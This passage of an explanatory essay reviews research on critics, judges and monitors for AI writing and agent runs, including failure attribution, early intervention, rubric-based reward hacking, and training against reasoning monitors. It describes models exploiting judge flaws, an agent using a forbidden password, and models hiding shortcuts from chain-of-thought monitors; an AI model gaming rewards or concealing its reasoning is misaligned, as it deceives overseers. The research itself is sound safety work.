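| Critic and writer trained in turn | 76.7 | 54.6 | 76.1% |

Training on revisions produced most of the improvement in writing, and the trained critic added a little more. The critic contributed a larger share in research reports. The last column is the nearest thing here to an answer key. It counts how many points from a reference list the report supports, so it partly measures omissions.

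Language models did nearly all the judging. GPT-OSS-120B rewarded the critic and chose which revisions the writer trained on, and other models graded the final texts. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the revisions, it agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 77.9% of the pairs where both had a preference. This agreement makes it less likely that the critic learned preferences specific to GPT-OSS-120B, but different models also make some of the same mistakes.

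In a small human check, three students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with the critic on 42 prompts and the original writer on three. They also preferred alternating training to a single stage, by 36 prompts to five. These results are clear, but the students judged the finished texts, not whether the critiques were correct, and they did not rate any research reports. Readers trained in writing might have chosen differently.

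I think the problem has mostly moved from the critic to the judge, where it may be somewhat easier because the judge sees two versions of a text and a description of what should have changed, and doesn't have to find the fault unaided. But a judge that can't recognise a gap in an argument can't reward the critique that identifies it. If the judge scores ornate prose higher, the critic will learn to recommend more of it.

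Rewarding successful revisions also discourages a critic from raising faults that the writer can't fix. In one test, a critic with 32 billion parameters suggested a thorough redesign of a martial-arts story, while one with 8 billion suggested a few local changes. A judge rated the larger critic's feedback higher, at 9.00 against 8.33. But the 8-billion-parameter writer scored only 3.50 for following the larger critic's advice, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's. Matching the critic to the writer makes sense for improving drafts, but it gives an error detector a bad incentive, because the most important fault in an essay may be one that writer can't fix.

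## Open-ended agent tasks

A judge that reads only an AI agent's final message may miss most of what the agent did, whereas a judge of an essay can see all of the work. The full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results, called its trajectory, can run to hundreds of steps, and even someone who reads all of it may not know how to label it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate records from a customer database. The user doesn't mention that the accounts department needs the old invoice numbers, so part of the goal is missing from the request. If the agent deletes those numbers, nobody may notice until the invoices go out a month later. Or the agent might delete the wrong table at step 12 and restore it from a backup at step 15, so the mistake does no lasting harm. It might also produce a perfect database by using a password from a colleague's files, which the company forbids,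 and a label based on the final database would count that run as a success.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. Ordinary programs, by contrast, often stop with an error message at the point of failure.

Developers use error detectors on trajectories for three different tasks, and each needs its own kind of label.

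| Task | What the detector reads | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the outcome | A finished run | Whether the run succeeded |
| Locate the decisive step | A failed run | Which step caused the failure |
| Predict failure in time to act | The steps so far | Whether the run later failed |

### Learning from real coding sessions

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an outcome judge for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They call it a critic, though it outputs probabilities instead of written descriptions of faults. Their data came from 38,241 conversations with users, which they split into about 152,000 segments. Each starts with a user's request and ends when the agent signals that it has finished.

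For just 6% of segments, the researchers knew whether the project had accepted, or "merged", the set of changes that included the agent's code. For 4% of segments, they could also calculate code survival, the share of the lines the agent wrote in that segment that remained in the merged version.

They trained the critic as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3 read each segment, and the user's next message if there was one, and recorded 24 behavioural features. Thirteen are faults in the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as frustration or a request to undo the work. The other two cover outside problems, such as a network failure. o3 never saw the outcome labels.
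2. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict these features for every segment and, where a label existed, whether the code had survived. In the best version, only code that survived in full counted as a success.
3. The trained critic then scored new runs. It took about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

Training on both kinds of label lets the critic learn from the 96% of segments with no survival label. On held-out sessions, it predicted code survival with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.65 without the behavioural features. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks with tests scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. But when the label was whether the project merged the code, the behavioural features lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.58. Two other ways of using the survival figures gave only 0.51 and 0.54.

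Wang, Chen and colleagues tried three uses of the critic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with hidden tests.

| Use | Result with the critic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: pick the best of eight attempts | 73.8% solved | 57.9% with a random pick |
| Early stopping: accept the first attempt that scores above 0.5 | 17.7 points better than a random pick, with 1.35 attempts on average | Eight attempts |
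| Data selection: choose sessions for training another agent | 47.8% solved | 46.6% before training, 46.2% with random sessions |

The ranking and early-stopping results cover only the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Ranking can't change the result on the other 352, so its gain over all 500 tasks is about 4.7 points. The early-stopping gain is hard to interpret, because the critic trained only on benchmarks gained 12.9 points in the same comparison even though it ranked attempts worse than chance. The data-selection gain is six more tasks out of 500, which could easily be luck. Choosing sessions whose code had actually survived raised the score to 50.4%.

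The behavioural features made the critic less dependent on which model had done the work. Without them, it improved the choice among four Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempts by 7.0 points but worsened the choice among Claude Opus 4.5 attempts by 8.1 points. With them, it improved the choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 points for Opus.

All of the available signs of success in real sessions leave something out.

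| Proxy for success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The project merged the changes | Which session deserves the credit, and what the user repaired by hand first |
| The code survived | Bugs that nobody noticed before merging, and useful work that produced no code |
| The user gave a good rating | Problems that the user discovered later |
| The user's next message was positive | Faults that the user didn't see or mention |
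| o3 recorded no bad behaviour | Faults that o3 missed or that aren't on its list |

A subtle security flaw could pass all these checks, and a critic trained on them would learn to approve it, just as it would learn to approve fluent errors that reviewers miss.

### What the final reply hides

The OpenHands critic reads the agent's steps. Many developers use a cheaper check, in which a model reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what this check misses on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled 100 cases correctly, and a program made 300 faulty runs by copying correct ones and planting one fault in each copy. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. For example, an agent that refunds the correct amount without checking whether the customer is eligible sends the same reply as one that checks.

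A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of these four types. It received exactly the same text for the matching correct runs and flagged them just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones, and the difference was zero for all four types. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, the share of these faults it flagged fell to between 20% and 26%, and the difference was still zero.

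When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference between the flag rates for faulty and correct runs was 0.69 instead of 1.00, so the instructions mattered as well as the extra information. Checking the steps didn't make the model check the reply too. It caught only nine of 50 invented promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records, and eight of the nine used the same sentence.

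The results were less clear for natural faults. Mohammadi had a model handle 60 cases itself, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. The judge that checked steps caught six of these, while the judge that saw only the reply caught 11. The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checker, compared with four for the other judge. In some of the planted faults, the reply stated a different refund from the one the agent had issued, a trace that natural faults might not leave.

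Judging success can be difficult even with the whole trajectory. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled 931 runs by agents operating phone apps. Any two annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a run had succeeded, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Six judging methods, each tried with five models, matched the final labels between 76% and 91% of the time. Judges built on GPT-5-mini tended to reject successful runs, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. Judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to accept failed runs, for instance when the user had asked for the nearest car park and the agent had ignored "nearest".

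### Locating the decisive step

A developer who knows only that a run failed doesn't know what to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that introduced the error behind the failure. The best method tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than guessing.

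An agent's original mistake can be hard to identify because its consequences often look worse. In one Who&When run, the agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the later steps trying to recover. A detector that scores each step separately may flag the last failed recovery attempt instead of the wrong click.

SOAP, a method from October 2026, tries to correct for this. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, built it to learn from runs that are known to have failed but have no labels on individual steps:

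1. A language model reads the failed runs, and SOAP stores the model's internal activity at each step as a list of numbers.
2. SOAP breaks these lists down into their main patterns. Most steps are sound even in failed runs, so the patterns mostly describe normal behaviour.
3. In a new failed run, each step gets an error score. The score is high if the step fits a chosen range of these patterns poorly.
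4. SOAP raises the score of an early step if later steps that depend on it look bad. It estimates this dependence from how much attention the language model pays to the early step when it reads the later ones.

The fourth step adds γ times a weighted average of the later steps' scores. Suppose a run consists of a wrong click with an error score of 4, a search on the wrong page with a score of 3, and a wrong final answer with a score of 5. The search depends entirely on the click, and the answer depends 80% on the click and 20% on the search. With γ = 0.6, the click's new score is

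4 + 0.6 × (1 × 3 + 0.8 × 5) / 1.8 = 6.3.

The search now scores 6.0 and the answer still scores 5, so SOAP correctly picks the click.

SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of Who&When's runs from automatically generated systems and 34.5% of its runs from hand-built systems. The best competing method using the same 9-billion-parameter model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%. The test sets were small, with only about 29 runs from hand-built systems.

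SOAP also uses some step labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings, including the range of patterns in the third step. On the automatically generated systems, accuracy before the fourth step was 39.2% with the chosen range but 12.2% with all the patterns. Those runs average about nine steps, so 12.2% is close to guessing.

The question of which step was decisive may not have a single right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps that caused failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. In and colleagues argue that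 Who&When therefore marks some reasonable answers as wrong. Models' rankings of the steps matched a ranking by number of expert marks much better than chance. But the experts didn't discuss their answers, so some of the disagreement may come from mistakes.

Rerunning the agent could settle some of these disputes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that blaming earlier events for a failure requires this kind of test. A developer would change the suspected step, let the agent continue, and see whether it now succeeds. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so this takes several reruns with and without the change. The developer also needs a way to tell whether each rerun succeeded, which is the label these tasks lack.

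### When an accurate warning does harm

A detector that predicts failure early could let a system intervene in time to prevent it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. The model's AUROC was 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the text the agent reads.

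They tested four versions of this with three agents. The table gives the range across agents, using the best version for each.

| Tasks | Success without intervention | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 57% to 70% | −25.5 to 0 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks with web and tools) | 19% to 47% | −30.0 to −4.4 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6% to 16% | +0.5 to +2.8 |

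On HotPotQA, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. In one case, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but an intervention made it search instead. After further interventions, it ran out of steps without answering.

Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

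p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56% for one agent, so intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time. The table shows what these rates would mean for 1,000 runs, and what would happen with a lower failure rate or less disruption.

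| Runs that fail without intervention | Share of good runs ruined | Runs rescued | Runs ruined | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 890 | 56% | 107 | 62 | +45 |
| 400 | 56% | 48 | 336 | −288 |
| 400 | 5% | 48 | 30 | +18 |

Intervening in the runs of an agent that usually succeeds can still help, but only if it rarely ruins a good run, because most of the runs would have succeeded anyway.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the detector's accuracy is secondary. That seems too strong, because d depends partly on how often the detector raises a false alarm. A perfect detector would never interrupt a good run, and they calculate that it would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. The real detector triggered at least three interventions on 78 of 100 tasks in one test, although the agent failed only 42 of them when left alone. A high AUROC doesn't show that 60% is a sensible cut-off.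 But changing the cut-off wasn't enough, since the best of six values still left that agent scoring about 3 points lower than with no intervention.

Using a detector to choose between finished runs, as the OpenHands critic does, avoids the disruption. Always choosing the better of two attempts would have added 7 to 11 points on HotPotQA. But the developer must be able to discard the other attempts, which is possible when an agent writes a program twice but not when it sends an email.

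Better advice can also make intervention more useful. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to give coding agents general guidance every five or ten steps. They first trained the critics on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, then trained some of them further on a judge's choices between better and worse critiques. Six agents solved between 3% and 22% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, and the best trained critic raised their success rates by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. One agent's success rate fell from 20.4% to 16.8% with an untrained critic but rose to 34.8% with a trained one.

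Without the critic, these agents failed at least 78% of the time, so there were few successful runs it could have harmed. Some of the improvement may also have come from getting agents to submit an answer. The agent with the largest gain did so in only 36% of its runs alone and in 83% with the critic, which reminded it when it was running out of steps.

### Tasks without tests

Most of these experiments used tasks with an answer key. SWE-bench has hidden tests that grade the agent's work, HotPotQA and GAIA have reference answers, and ALFWorld has a simulator that can check whether the agent has completed the task. SOAP starts with runs already known to have failed, and Mohammadi's main results use planted faults. Applying any of these results to a task like the database clean-up requires extrapolation. The most direct evidence on whether they carry over is discouraging, since the OpenHands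 critic trained only on tasks with tests did no better than guessing on real sessions.

The formula for intervention applies to any task, but Vasudev and colleagues warn that rates estimated in one domain are likely to be unreliable in another. They recommend a new pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without intervention. Without tests, people would have to grade those runs. Suppose two graders disagree about 12% of runs, as the phone annotators did, and one grades the runs with intervention while the other grades those without. In a pilot of 50 tasks, about six would then appear to have been rescued or ruined even if the intervention had changed nothing.

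## What happens when a model is trained against the detector

Using a detector to choose between finished agent runs does not change the agent. But if a developer uses the detector's score as a reward, training makes the agent more likely to produce work that passes, and the remaining errors are increasingly ones the detector misses.

### How selection changes the remaining errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports. Of these, 200 contain a wrong calculation, 200 contain an inference that doesn't follow from the evidence, and 600 are sound. The detector catches 90% of the wrong calculations and 20% of the bad inferences, and never flags a sound report. If the developer discards every flagged report, there remain 600 sound reports, 20 with wrong calculations, and 160 with bad inferences. The share of reports with an error falls from 40% to 23%, but bad inferences now make up 89% of the errors,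 up from half.

We can treat training as repeating this step, which makes each kind of report more or less common depending on how likely it is to pass.

| Rounds of selection | Reports with an error | Share of errors that are bad inferences | Share of errors the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 23% | 89% | 28% |
| 2 | 18% | 98% | 21% |
| 5 | 10% | Almost 100% | 20% |

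The reports improve, but the detector's recall falls from 55% to 20% even though the detector hasn't changed. After five rounds it flags only 2% of the reports. A developer who still assumed a recall of 55% would conclude that about 3.6% of the reports contain an error, when nearly 10% do.

The reports can also get worse. Real detectors flag some sound work, for example when a critic invents faults. Suppose this detector flags 30% of sound reports, perhaps because those reports admit more uncertainty. A report with a bad inference is then more likely to pass than a sound one.

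| Rounds of selection | Reports that pass the detector | Reports that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 74% | 61% |
| 10 | 76% | 44% |

At first, quality rises because the wrong calculations disappear. Later, bad inferences displace sound work while the detector's score keeps going up.

### Judges that credit unmet criteria

In several experiments from 2026, training models on rubrics produced curves of this shape. A rubric for a medical question might require an answer to include a drug's side effects and advice on when to see a doctor. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

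A model can exploit this reward when the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or when the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models not used in training marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

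Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise could occur even if the model isn't exploiting the judge's random mistakes, because those mistakes will make up more of the new credits as real improvement slows. But with the weaker judge, the model's score also fell on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end.

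The weaker judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer never made, or credited a related point instead of the required one. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

### Rubrics that omit what matters

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained under the stronger judge. The panel chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't.

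On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Part of the reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

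The panel's preferences without a rubric aren't an answer key either, but language-model judges usually favour longer answers, so a bias towards length is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so a rubric is likely to miss some faults, as is a detector that checks a list of known ones.

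### How soon a model finds a planted bias

With ordinary judges, it is hard to know which flaw a model is exploiting or when it started. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built known flaws into the scoring. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the combined score and tracked the normal score separately.

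They tried four features on two tasks. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, where the combined score typically rose while the normal score fell or levelled off. They counted exploitation as starting once the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step when exploitation began |
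|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than poor ones. Models generally began exploiting a feature sooner when its ratio was higher, probably because training that rewarded good answers also made the feature more common. If this pattern holds beyond these six runs, the first flaws a model exploits will tend to involve features that are more common in good answers, and those flaws are also the hardest for a developer to notice.

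Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly, except in the case of the format. The model produced that format only 66% of the time even when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Exploitation could also greatly reduce performance. Training with the normal judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

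In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus during the experiment. But a training run without exploitation is only weak evidence that a detector has no exploitable flaw, since a longer run or a different model might find one.

### Dropping criteria at random

A trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward every time the judge applies that criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair.

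They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate benchmarks, scored by both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. If Sonnet were only stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they wouldn't have fallen as GPT-4o-mini's rose.

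The table gives the stronger judge's scores for this model.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks hardly differed, so dropout mainly helps a developer who can't tell when to stop training. Each result comes from a single training run.

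Dropping criteria independently works less well when several of them state nearly the same requirement. If three criteria overlap this way and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group removes the requirement 50% of the time, and Yang and colleagues found that this improved the results further. But no version of dropout can add a criterion that the rubric's author left out.

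Mahmoud and colleagues offer another way to decide when to stop training, without a stronger judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The measure still relies on the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits.

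### Using a few true answers as an anchor

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes RLME, a method with a simpler reward. A judge reads a solution and is asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model judged its own solutions to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained on the true answers.

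With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions began to repeat their final answers and include empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model being trained found phrases that raised the scores from most of them. Majority-vote rewards can collapse in a similar way, though there the model learns to give the same answer across samples instead of writing text that a judge scores highly.

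Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the true answer for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly at 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution a 95% chance of being right and a wrong but persuasive one 99%. The rewards are −0.05 and −0.01, so the wrong solution gets the higher reward. But a judge that can see the true answer might give the wrong solution a 0.1% chance, for a reward of −6.9. If this happens on 1% of problems, the persuasive solution averages about −0.08, which is worse than the correct solution's −0.05.

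The anchor works only if the model can't tell which problems have known answers. In this experiment, all the problems were school mathematics, and only the judge saw the answers. A developer who anchored on mathematics while training on essays would not have this protection, because the model could learn to be correct in mathematics and merely persuasive in essays. A random sample of the essays, with verdicts from experts, would be a safer anchor.

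### Critics trained alongside the model

A fixed detector keeps the same blind spots, so developers can keep training it on the model's latest work. In RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), a method from 2025, a critic predicts an answer's most likely fault, such as a false claim or an input that would crash a program. An outside checker then tests for that fault. The critic earns a reward if the fault is real, and the model earns one if it isn't. As the model stops making one kind of error, the critic must find other kinds to keep earning rewards.

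RLAC reduces the amount of checking because the checker tests only one suspected fault instead of everything that might be wrong. But RLAC still needs an accurate checker. A program can test whether code crashes, but no comparable test exists for whether an essay's central argument fails.

Another method, RARO, dates from November 2025 and replaces the checker with examples of expert work. Its critic compares an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question and picks the one it classifies as the expert's. The model earns a reward when the critic picks wrong. This requires an expert answer to each training question. The critic learns to detect differences from experts, so it won't catch errors that experts also make, and the differences it does detect may be stylistic. Judges trained on professional edits had a similar problem, since they could do well partly by recognising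 AI writing.

Updating the judge doesn't help unless something outside the model corrects the judge. In the main RLME experiment, the judge was the model itself and changed with every training step, but the model still learned to fool it.

### Renewing the expert feedback

Experts can provide that correction, though they can't grade every answer. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. They trained each model against a grader built from that same model, and periodically corrected the grader with new expert feedback. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing comments and giving a score out of 100.

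One version of the method changes only the grader's instructions:

1. The expert grades some of the model's current work, and a strong model turns the comments into a rubric for the grader.
2. The model trains against the grader for 50 steps.
3. The expert scores about 100 new pieces.
4. If the expert's scores have fallen significantly, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise, training continues with the same grader.

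The other version fine-tunes the grader on the expert's written feedback at fixed intervals, without waiting for the scores to fall. Ye and Benton compared both versions with training directly on the expert's scores, which required roughly 100,000 grades. The table shows what share of the improvement from direct training each method achieved.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader, stopped before the expert's score fell | 8% | 39% |
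| Grader with renewed instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer grades, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

On research plans, giving the grader new instructions worked no better than leaving it unchanged. Even on stories, most of the gain came before the second update. Fine-tuning the grader worked much better, provided it learned from the expert's comments. A grader trained only on the numerical scores became exploitable within 200 steps of each update.

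The savings look smaller if the expert is a person. For research plans, the fine-tuned version that used the fewest grades still needed 3,000 before training began and 1,500 more at each update. TASTE's researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, and at that rate the first 3,000 grades would take 500 hours. The method also trains the model towards the expert's judgement, including its mistakes. Since the same expert supplied the final scores, recovering 100% of the improvement doesn't show that the research plans would work.

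### A penalty on written reasoning

Some detectors read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, because shortcuts are often mentioned there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which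 suggests that the penalty caused the change.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with their signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126. Openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. The 61% drop measures how often certain words appeared, so it greatly overstates the fall in openly discussed shortcuts. A developer who tracked only those words would have thought the problem was going away.

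### Training with a detector or keeping it to measure

Training on a detector's score can remove errors that measurement alone would leave in the model. One round of selection cut the error rate from 40% to 23% in the first example, and in the rubric experiments the independent scores rose before they fell. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI, reports a similar pattern for detectors that read reasoning. Adding such a detector to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved with light training, but with heavier training they learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

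The argument for using a detector only for measurement is that training on its score makes the score less informative. The rubric experiments could detect a decline because their separate judge was not part of the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes the same argument about accidental training on written reasoning at Anthropic. Such training may hide bad behaviour or make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. Later models that learn from the affected reasoning could inherit the problem. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on reading the reasoning, which limits the immediate harm.

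A developer with two detectors can train on one and measure with the other. This works best if the detectors miss different errors, which is hard to arrange because language models make so many of the same mistakes. In the first example, a second detector that also caught only 20% of bad inferences would be no better than the first at finding the remaining errors.

Records of a training run can provide another check. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares a model's early and late answers without being told which bias they had planted. It dated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that read the reasoning from each step separately missed three of the six cases. But the agent detects behavior that becomes more common during training, so it might miss an error that was common from the start.

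I would train on a detector when its mistakes do little harm and are easy to discover later, as with the style of a draft. For safety research, where a false sense of security could do great harm, I would keep at least one good detector out of training. Even that detector loses some of its value if developers keep changing the training until the model's work passes, because they are then selecting for errors it misses. They would also need experts to search a fresh sample of the trained model's work for errors, since the recall they measured before training no longer applies.
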